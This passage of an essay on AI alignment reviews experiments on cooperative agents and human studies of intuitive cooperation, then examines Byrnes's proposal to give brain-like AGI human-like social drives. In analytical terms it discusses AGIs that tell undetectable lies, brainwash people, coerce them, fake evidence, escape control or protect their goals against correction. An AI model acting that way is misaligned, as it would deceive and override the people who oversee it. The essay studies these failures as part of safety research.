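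Grouping cooperative agents together raised the scores a great deal. In Cleanup, the program ranked agents by how much they had cleaned in their last game and put those with similar ranks in the same group. The grouping didn't work without the evolved intrinsic rewards. As in Frank's argument, a cooperative agent benefited by getting better partners. But the program measured cleaning directly, so no agent could fake it, whereas a more capable learner might try to deceive a real partner.

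Random groups did equally well when all five players shared one reward network and evolution selected networks by the group's total score. In Cleanup, the best shared networks mostly rewarded players for seeing others rewarded. The reward for Harvest was more complicated, perhaps because players also had to stop others from taking too many apples.

Wang and colleagues didn't vary the learners' capability either, but one comparison suggests that a social drive can require some capability to work. Rewards based on what other agents expected to receive worked less well than rewards based on what those agents had recently received. The researchers think this is because the agents first had to learn to make good predictions. All the agents knew exactly how much reward the others got, which people never do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies whether agents can cooperate without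 that information.

*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) did vary the learners' capability. It extended the optimal reward problem to a pair of planners that shared one score. The pair had to gather food from five corridors and repair a shelter that broke with probability 0.3 on each step. Each planner used PGRD, the gradient method described earlier, to adjust its reward for visiting places it had not been to lately. Usually, one planner learned a positive reward for such visits and became the forager, while the other learned a slightly negative one and stayed at the shelter.

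With these separate rewards, the pair scored higher than planners rewarded only with the team's score, at every amount of computing time tested. The rewards also helped them divide the work, except at the greatest planning depth, where planners rewarded only with the team's score specialised at least as well. Liu and colleagues explain that deeper planning made this part of the reward unnecessary, as in the earlier corridor experiments. However, a liking for new places isn't a social drive, and the planners had no conflict of interest for a social drive to resolve.

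Even a fully shared reward may not be enough when only one member of a team improves. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) paired planners that differed only in how far they looked ahead. In one task, two deep planners scored 1,490 and two shallow planners scored 0, but a mixed pair scored −20. A version of the deep planner designed to allow for its partner's capability did only a little better, at −2. Selfishness can't explain the failure, because both planners had the same reward. The scores are medians of only five runs.

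### Whether thinking makes people less cooperative

Psychologists have tested a related idea in people, the *social heuristics hypothesis*. As *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* explains it, people learn habits that usually work in daily life, where reputation and punishment matter, and then apply them automatically in unfamiliar situations, such as an anonymous game played only once. If they stop to think, they may notice that defecting has no consequences there.

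In a typical experiment, some people have to decide quickly whether to cooperate, while others have to wait. David Rand combined 67 such studies, with 17,647 participants, in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by about 6 percentage points in games where defecting clearly earned more. It made no significant difference in games where cooperating could be in a person's own interest. These results fit an earlier paper, *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, and are what one would expect if cooperative habits partly substitute for foresight.

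Two later replications did not find this effect, one in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* and a large registered one by Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017). Part of the dispute is about how to treat participants who miss the time limit. Excluding them may make the groups incomparable, but including them weakens the test. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, designed experiments to deal with this problem and again found more cooperation under time pressure.

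A later meta-analysis of 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, which kept the late responders, put the overall effect at only 2.2 percentage points. Without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason, the estimate fell to 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Telling people to follow their emotions may also suggest that they ought to be generous, so these six experiments are weak evidence about intuition in general.

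The effect may also vary with age and with the kind of behaviour. *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation* (Nava, Margoni and colleagues, 2023) tested 382 people aged 12 to 79 and found that intuition favoured cooperation only from about age 20. This would make sense if people need years of experience to form the habit of cooperating. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* reports experiments in which punishing defectors seemed to depend more on deliberation than on intuition. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), a broader meta-analysis, concludes that intuition favours self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when this is risky for themselves) and dislike having less than others.

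Together, these results count against the idea that people cooperate mainly because they haven't thought about it. They are much weaker evidence about what a large increase in capability would do, because a few more seconds of thought don't give someone a better memory or power over others. The hypothesis is also about learned habits, which can change while the underlying drives stay the same.

### Whose score counts

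Samuelson and Swinkels, like the other economists, judge a drive by how many descendants it helps the individual leave. By that standard, kindness to an unrelated stranger who can never repay it or tell anyone about it is a mistake. The designers of an AGI may want this kindness, because they care about what happens to the stranger.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best way to treat a powerless partner depends on the learner's objective. Mutual cooperation earns the two players 6 points in total, while exploitation earns the learner 5 and the partner 0. Exploitation is therefore best for the learner's own score, but cooperation is best for the pair. The table compares two learners that behaved identically while their partners could retaliate.

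| Bonus for mutual cooperation | Behaviour towards a powerless partner | Learner's payoff per round | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Defects | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | Cooperates | 3 | 6 |

If the evaluation objective is the learner's own payoff, the bonus of 0.8 is still optimal after the learner gains power, but it no longer produces prosocial behaviour. The bonus of 2.5 still produces prosocial behaviour, though it is no longer optimal. So a bonus that stops being optimal doesn't necessarily stop producing prosocial behaviour, or vice versa.

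The conjecture that special rewards lose their benefit as a learner's limits disappear is about which reward is best, so it doesn't predict that a kind learner will turn selfish as it becomes more capable. If the designers score the learner by the pair's total, an unlimited learner rewarded with that total would cooperate even with a powerless partner. Concern for the partner is then part of the objective and doesn't have to make up for any limitation.

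Wang and colleagues' simulations also show that the score used to select rewards can matter. In random groups, selecting rewards by each agent's own score mostly failed to produce cooperation, while selecting them by the group's total succeeded. But the successful version also gave everyone in a group the same reward network, so the score may not explain the whole difference.

If the search includes only partners who can retaliate, bonuses of 0.8 and 2.5 get identical scores whichever objective the designer uses. So even scoring by the pair's total doesn't guarantee that the search will select a strong enough drive.

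## Whether human-like social drives would keep working in a more capable brain-like AGI

The programmers of a brain-like AGI could start from the drives that make people kind, instead of relying on a search to find a social drive. Byrnes, who works at the research organisation Astera, has developed this idea for years. He reasons that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI probably can too.

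In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes imagines that somebody has discovered how the brain's cortex produces intelligence and asks him what reward function to write. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for the plan with the best chance of avoiding it. His proposal is speculative, because his account of human social drives is a hypothesis about the brain and nobody has built a brain-like AGI.

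### How a brain could reward thoughts it can't read

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It supplies the reward, for instance by making pain bad and making food good when a person is hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which supports this approach, compares the learning subsystem to a neural network, with the steering subsystem determining what it has to learn.

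This division makes social drives hard to explain. The cortex builds its concepts from scratch, so they have no labels that the steering subsystem could read. One pattern of activity might represent the fact that a friend finds you charming, but genes can't specify which pattern, because each brain builds its own. Yet learning this fact feels good immediately. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*.

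His solution starts with fear of spiders. The brainstem has a crude innate detector for skittering shapes, which triggers a jolt of alarm. Predictors in the learning subsystem learn which concepts go with that jolt, and their output can then trigger it too. After that, a person feels alarm just from hearing that a spider is behind them.

Byrnes proposes that social drives use the same machinery in four steps:

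1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means "thinking about another person". Predictors learn to switch it on for absent people as well.
2. The signal briefly turns the brain's attention away from its own body. Any concepts of feelings that are active at that moment then describe the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, the active concept is her stress.
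3. Other predictors have already learned, from the person's own experience, which of these concepts go with pleasure and which with displeasure. They now respond to Zoe's apparent feelings, and the steering subsystem learns that somebody else seems pleased or displeased.
4. The steering subsystem turns this into reward. Whether the reward is positive or negative depends on whether the brain currently treats Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and its size depends on how important she seems.

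Byrnes gives no formula, but the last step amounts roughly to

$$r = a \times f \times p$$

Here p is how pleased the other person seems (negative for displeasure), f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is arousal, which reflects how much is at stake. The reward is therefore negative when a friend is distressed and positive when an enemy is.

The same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly when somebody makes eye contact with you or says hello, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. If they are pleased, they are often pleased with you, so you learn to want that. Byrnes names four kinds of reward according to who the other person is and what they are thinking about.

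| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: you want them to feel good | *Approval Reward*: you want them to feel good about you |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: you want them to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors. But he calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best", and nobody has identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. Rats free trapped companions only when they feel friendly towards them, which fits the proposal, but Byrnes points out that rats might simply find other rats' happy squeaks rewarding.

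The hypothesis is also hard to test. When a reader of *Social drives 1* (2025) suggested experiments on guilt, envy and stage fright, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result, because so many steps separate the theory from anything a psychologist can measure. The hypothesis is therefore a weak basis for predicting an AGI's behaviour, even if it is roughly right about people.

### Sympathy, approval and pride

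Byrnes thinks a powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward would pursue people's pleasure ruthlessly, for example by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. He relies on Approval Reward to restrain it, because people generally disapprove of those who override their wishes.

*Social drives 2* (2025) uses Approval Reward to explain why people want credit, avoid blame, seek status, and follow the norms of those they admire. Byrnes also explains *pride* as a small reward people get for imagining that somebody they admire would approve of them. He guesses that a typical person may imagine this 10,000 times a day.

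Imagination can be rewarding for the same reason that an unseen spider can be frightening. If people felt bad only when they could see the spider, they would learn to feel safe by closing their eyes. The predictors prevent this because they feed into the reward. Likewise, someone whose friends admire honesty can enjoy being honest even when none of them is there.

Ordinary reinforcement learning probably wouldn't produce pride. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, December 2025) argues that if a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed a rule, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules, and would deceive them if that worked better. A brain-like AGI would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote one, and they don't yet know how. Language models differ because they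 pick up some approval-seeking behaviour by imitating people.

### When nobody could catch the learner

In the 2026 notes, Byrnes argues both a pessimist's and an optimist's side on several possible failures. The pessimist starts with the theory that people generally act to gain prestige, which seems true at least some of the time. A powerful AGI with the same motive could brainwash people into admiring it. The pessimist then considers Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which occurs to him because getting caught is at least possible. A far more capable AGI could devise lies with practically no chance of discovery.

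The optimist replies that Byrnes mainly fears falling short of his own standard of being honest and correct, and that fear of exposure doesn't explain how he behaves. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But he is hardly bothered by disagreeing publicly when he is confident he is right, even though he knows some people will think less of him.

People can also take pride in meeting the standards of someone who could never catch them falling short. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives the examples of Jesus and a cartoon character. A learner can't brainwash a cartoon character or gain power over it, so this motive gives the learner no reason to try.

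The dispute becomes clearer if the cost of lying has two parts. Suppose a lie gains the learner g, the chance of discovery is q, exposure would cost it c, and the lie costs it v in pride whether or not anyone finds out. The learner lies if

$$g > qc + v$$

More power and skill can bring q close to zero, as in the prisoner's dilemma where the partner could no longer retaliate. The learner then stays honest only if v exceeds g. The pessimist thinks v is mostly a disguised form of qc, while the optimist thinks it is a separate motive.

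Even if v is separate, it may need upkeep. The pessimist points out that people often become unstable or behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years in power. Byrnes concedes that Lee's power wasn't absolute. One leader is also little evidence about what a drive does in general.

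*Social drives 2* also leaves this question open. It compares private guilt to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside, even when you know the spider can't get out. Byrnes claims only that such a feeling lasts in the short term.

The feeling could fade quickly in an AGI that talks to thousands of people at once. If each undetected lie weakened the feeling by 1%, to pick an illustrative number, 37% of it would remain after 100 lies and almost none after 1,000. Such an AGI could tell that many lies within a day. But a learner that never lies doesn't have the experience that would weaken the feeling, so a feeling strong enough to prevent lying might last.

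Whether pride would keep working in a more capable AGI may depend on what produces pride, which psychologists disagree about. The UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride* presents pride and shame as estimates of how an action will affect the value that others place on a person, which mattered because our ancestors depended on others' help. If pride is only such an estimate, a learner that correctly saw it needed nobody's help might feel little of it. Sznycer (2019) describes an older group of theories in which pride depends critically on how people judge themselves. Under those theories, pride could more easily persist as the learner became more powerful.

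Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but "it's not automatic". He thinks they survive only if the learner comes to value honesty in the right way.

### Principles against long-range goals

An AGI with both rewards would have a goal for the future (more pleasure and less suffering) and principles about how to act now. The pessimist worries that the goal would eventually override the principles. In a related problem, which AI safety researchers call the *nearest unblocked strategy*, an agent responds to a rule against its preferred plan by switching to the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. An AGI that respected social norms but wanted as much pleasure as possible might gradually change the norms until people accepted the future it wanted.

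The optimist objects that this argument treats the principles as short-sighted. An AGI that cared about respecting people could notice that it was shifting their culture and disapprove of doing so. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single powerful AGI could plan ahead for its principles as well as its goals. Byrnes suggests it might see both as parts of one life story, in which it is a good companion now and helps bring about a good future.

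The pessimist objects that the optimist is being inconsistent: principles are supposed to restrain the AGI because they aren't about consequences, yet they are also supposed to be far-sighted. Byrnes answers that Approval Reward produces a mixture of desires, some about consequences and some about principles. But he argues only that the principles might prevail when the two conflict, and gives no reason to expect that they will.

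He also argues more generally that a workable balance exists. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override everything else and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so some strength in between should influence behavior without taking over.

A simple calculation, which is not from Byrnes, shows how this range could shrink as the learner becomes more capable. Suppose the learner gives weight w to each unit of pleasure it causes and gets 1 unit of pride from respecting people's wishes. It can help people in ways they accept, which causes 2 units of pleasure and preserves its pride. Or it can force pleasure on them, which causes K units and costs it the pride. It prefers force if

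$$Kw > 2w + 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w > \frac{1}{K-2}$$

At K = 100, the learner respects people's wishes at any weight below about 0.01. If better technology raises K to a million, that limit falls to about one in a million. A weight of 0.005 would work well in the weaker learner but fail badly in the stronger one.

The result would change if the loss of pride grew with the size of the violation, or if extra pleasure counted for less and less. Either is plausible in people, who tend to think that coercing a million people is worse than coercing one. But the programmers would have to build in one of these properties or check for it, because tests on a weak learner might not show whether the learner had it.

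Byrnes rejects the pessimist's original view that the problem is unsolvable in principle, but he still considers it a possible failure in practice and doesn't know what the right balance would be.

### Whether the drives should keep learning

The steering subsystem depends on labels, such as a signal that an action was honest or that a person was happy. The AGI learns from these labels to have what Byrnes calls *visceral reactions*, which make some thoughts attractive and others unpleasant. Its programmers would have to decide whether these reactions should ever stop changing.

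If the reactions keep changing, they follow the labels even when the labels become wrong. Suppose people label an AGI's answers as honest or dishonest, and the AGI learns to fake evidence that nobody can detect. People will label some of its lies as honest, and its sense of honesty will change to match. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, another of Byrnes's posts, argues that continued learning tends to fit an AGI's motives too closely to its reward, including the reward's errors. If the reward includes human feedback, the AGI may force people to give it good feedback.

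If the reactions stop changing, the AGI's concepts can still change, and the reactions may no longer fit them. For example, an AGI might learn to feel bad about "a person in pain" and later come to think of people as patterns of information that can run on a computer. It might then fail to react to a simulated person's pain, or react to a recording of somebody else's. Byrnes thinks an AGI could make this shift just by thinking carefully about philosophy, without any new technology.

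He describes a similar dilemma about values. If programmers don't lock in any values, not even the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock some in, they rule out moral progress and may make the AGI brittle when its understanding changes.

Byrnes used to reject one plan after another because each ran into a problem on one side of these dilemmas. He now accepts both dilemmas as unavoidable and thinks humanity would face them even without AGI. Where programmers have to choose, he mostly favours letting the reactions keep updating and not locking in values, which is how people already live. He would also delay some of the changes by having the AGI advise people before anyone uses radical new technology. He hopes the AGI would use its foresight to protect the values it cares about.

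This choice makes the problem of undetectable lies harder. If the AGI keeps revising its sense of honesty based on what happens, each successful lie can teach it that lying is fine. It also needs a continuing supply of accurate labels, which are as hard to provide for honesty as for any standard like "treats people well". A commenter on the 2026 notes proposed that the AGI should predict where its own changes would lead and refuse those that would end in something like torture, but acknowledged that this requires decent starting values and some willingness to defer to people.

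### Feelings that might rest on a mistake

Byrnes knows an eight-year-old who begs adults to watch him beat a video game. They tell him they don't care, but he still beams when they watch. *Social drives 2* explains this as Approval Reward combined with the *typical mind fallacy*, the assumption that other people feel as you do. The boy finds the game thrilling, so he feels that his audience does too, and their imagined pleasure rewards him.

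The same mechanism could motivate an AGI to share its discoveries, which Byrnes would like it to do. But if the mechanism works only because the learner is wrong about other people, a better learner would correct the mistake and lose the motive. Byrnes acknowledges that such an error is unlikely to last long in a smart AGI.

He now leans towards a different explanation, in which thoughts about one's own excitement and thoughts about another person interfere with each other. This "cross-talk" wouldn't involve a false belief, so it might survive in a learner that understood people perfectly.

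Byrnes's examples conflict on whether the feeling depends on a mistaken belief. He observes that children share their special interests less as they grow up and understand others better, which suggests that it does. But he still feels that readers are as excited as he is by every technical detail of his posts, although he knows they probably aren't. That is easier to explain if the feeling doesn't depend on the belief. He considers the question important and hasn't settled it.

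### Who counts as a person

Sympathy can leave out people it should include, or include things it shouldn't. People's detectors for faces and voices respond reliably to family members and not to bacteria, but people and cultures disagree about cases in between, such as flies. An AGI whose detectors were too narrow might treat people the way people treat bacteria, while one whose detectors were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

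Better perception wouldn't necessarily fix this, because sympathy rewards some mistakes. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and a person can end that feeling by helping or by looking away. *Social drives 1* lists other ways to end it, such as treating the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, or as secretly fine. A more capable learner might get better at both helping and finding excuses not to help.

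Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is part of the reason people don't always look away, since they like to see themselves as compassionate. For an AGI, he suggests using ordinary machine-learning classifiers to recognise human faces and voices. He would aim its concern specifically at people, so it would treat animals well only to the extent that people want it to.

The boundary may also be gradual. A commenter on the 2026 notes pointed out that an AGI could care about everyone but give far too little weight to those distant from it in place or ideology. Such an AGI might devote itself to one country's security at the expense of everyone else.

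### Which drives to copy

Byrnes would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward by setting the AGI to treat everyone as a friend. The AGI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He also sees no use in copying the many other social drives he thinks people have, such as a drive to be feared. He would leave out even love, because he doesn't think it would teach engineers anything that Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward don't.

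An AGI that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, because in Byrnes's model people read others' feelings with predictors trained on their own feelings. He suggests keeping spite at a very low level, including it only during training, or finding a way round the problem. A commenter doubted that the friendly and hostile halves can be separated at all, and expected more capable systems to resist the separation more strongly.

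Programmers would also need the AGI to take pride in the right things. Byrnes describes two ways people come to be proud of something. In the *person-first* pathway, Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires love wine. In the *desire-first* pathway, he loves wine first, then comes to admire other people who love it, imagines their approval, and feels proud of sharing their taste.

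The person-first pathway looks easier to control because programmers could choose whose approval the AGI wants, but they couldn't choose how it got that approval. Suppose they choose someone called Hugh. He would approve of some honest actions and some dishonest ones, but all of them would end with him expressing approval, so the AGI would learn to seek that expression. Byrnes also expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AGI comes across.

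Byrnes therefore prefers pride that grows from an innate interest. Programmers could make the AGI find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. By itself this would do little for safety, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion. But he hopes the AGI would come to admire people who seek and share the truth, and then take pride in doing the same. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and would want it to advise people on how to deal with dangerous AI.

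He says that this plan copies part of his own temperament and that he likes it partly because it is familiar. He also expects it to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse. An AGI that cared too much about the future might escape and act on its own, and one that cared too little would give poor advice. He would still have the AGI want some approval from other people, because it needs someone to share its discoveries with and because wanting approval encourages it to respect others.

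### Which arguments depend on the learner's limits

Byrnes explains the evolution of Approval Reward much as Samuelson and Swinkels explain other drives. People often fail to plan for approval when it would be useful, especially when they are young, so they do better if they want it for its own sake. He doesn't expect this reasoning to apply to AGIs, so on his account Approval Reward makes up for a limitation that a capable AGI wouldn't have.

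A more capable brain-like AGI could get what it wants for itself without a human-like social drive, but it would keep the drive if its programmers had written it in.

The argument about getting caught follows most directly from the results on limited learners, because fear of exposure stops restraining a learner once it can reliably hide what it does. The preference for desire-first pride has a similar basis. A clumsy liar can most easily seem honest by being honest, so a reward for seeming honest could work well until the learner became good at deception. The worry about false beliefs also concerns a drive that works because the learner's model is wrong, but here the error helps the designer.

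Any learner with both goals and principles would face the conflict between them. The earlier results add only that a balance found with a weak learner may not work for a strong one, as in the calculation where the hidden worm became visible.

The dilemma about updating is largely independent, because it comes from changes in the world and in the learner's concepts. Experiments in which agents suddenly began to exploit faulty rewards support the concern about wrong labels, but those rewards weren't compensating for a weakness in the agents. Deciding who should count as a person is also independent, because experiments on foraging or planning can't show whether flies deserve sympathy.

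### Rival views

Some researchers expect an AGI's values to become more stable as it becomes more capable. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, an earlier post, Byrnes argues that an AGI that valued human flourishing wouldn't deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge the idea of doing so by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't respond to a threat against it by learning to call a paper circle "the moon". Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory also predicts that a learner will acquire values early and then protect them.

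A commenter on the post objected that people fail at this all the time. Psychologists at USC Dornsife found some evidence that people's values can last. Participants came to care more about someone whose happiness they had learned to associate with a reward, and still did after the rewards stopped. But the researchers didn't test whether this concern would survive a large gain in intelligence or power.

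Approval Reward might weaken this protection. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes argues that an AGI without Approval Reward would want to keep its goals, because keeping them is the best way to achieve them. People's wishes about their own desires come mostly from what their friends and idols admire, which doesn't particularly push them to keep the same desires. An AGI with human-like pride might therefore accept changes to its values that a more single-minded AGI would resist. That would help programmers correct its mistakes but could also make its kindness less secure.

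*Perils* describes learning as a process that finds and exploits the errors in a reward. This partly supports a harsher view, that no reward expressed as a single number stays safe when a learner optimises it strongly enough. That claim is too strong if it covers every possible reward, because a reward that matched the designer's objective exactly would have no errors to exploit. In practice, though, nobody can write down such a reward for treating people well.

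Human-like drives might do somewhat better than most rewards, because they respond to thoughts as well as actions. An AGI with Approval Reward could feel bad as soon as it considered a plan to deceive people. However, it might learn to avoid noticing that the plan was deceptive, much as people avoid thinking about suffering.

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, by Kaj Sotala, suggests that when people simulate someone's wishes, they already feel some desire to fulfil them, even if that person is a stranger. If so, an AI that got better at simulating people might also become kinder. Byrnes's model gives a reason to doubt this, because an enemy can use the same understanding of someone's feelings to hurt them. Under Byrnes's hypothesis, better simulation helps people only if the AGI regards them as friends.

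Other critics question the use of humans as evidence. A commenter on the post about approval-directed agents argued that if people have the same problem as the AI, they can't prove that it is solvable. *Endogenous alignment* endorses Byrnes's research and points out that adults can teach children good behaviour because children have instincts that make them teachable. But parents start out with far more knowledge and power than their children, and programmers may not keep that advantage over an AGI.

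One alternative to social drives is to make the AI dislike risk, though like fear of exposure, this restrains an AI only while rebellion might fail. A commenter on the 2026 notes, drawing on *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, argued that such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that if people had to approve its plans, it would have reason to offer plans that sounded good instead of ones that would work. If people let it act freely, it could take what it wanted without risk. The commenter agreed that this was a flaw but still thought the approach could work.

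In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for a more modest standard, under which an AI's principles needn't resemble human virtue as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. A drive could then be good enough even if it would fail in some situation that never arises. Carlsmith concedes that an AI might still turn to the nearest unblocked strategy or only pretend to have good motives.
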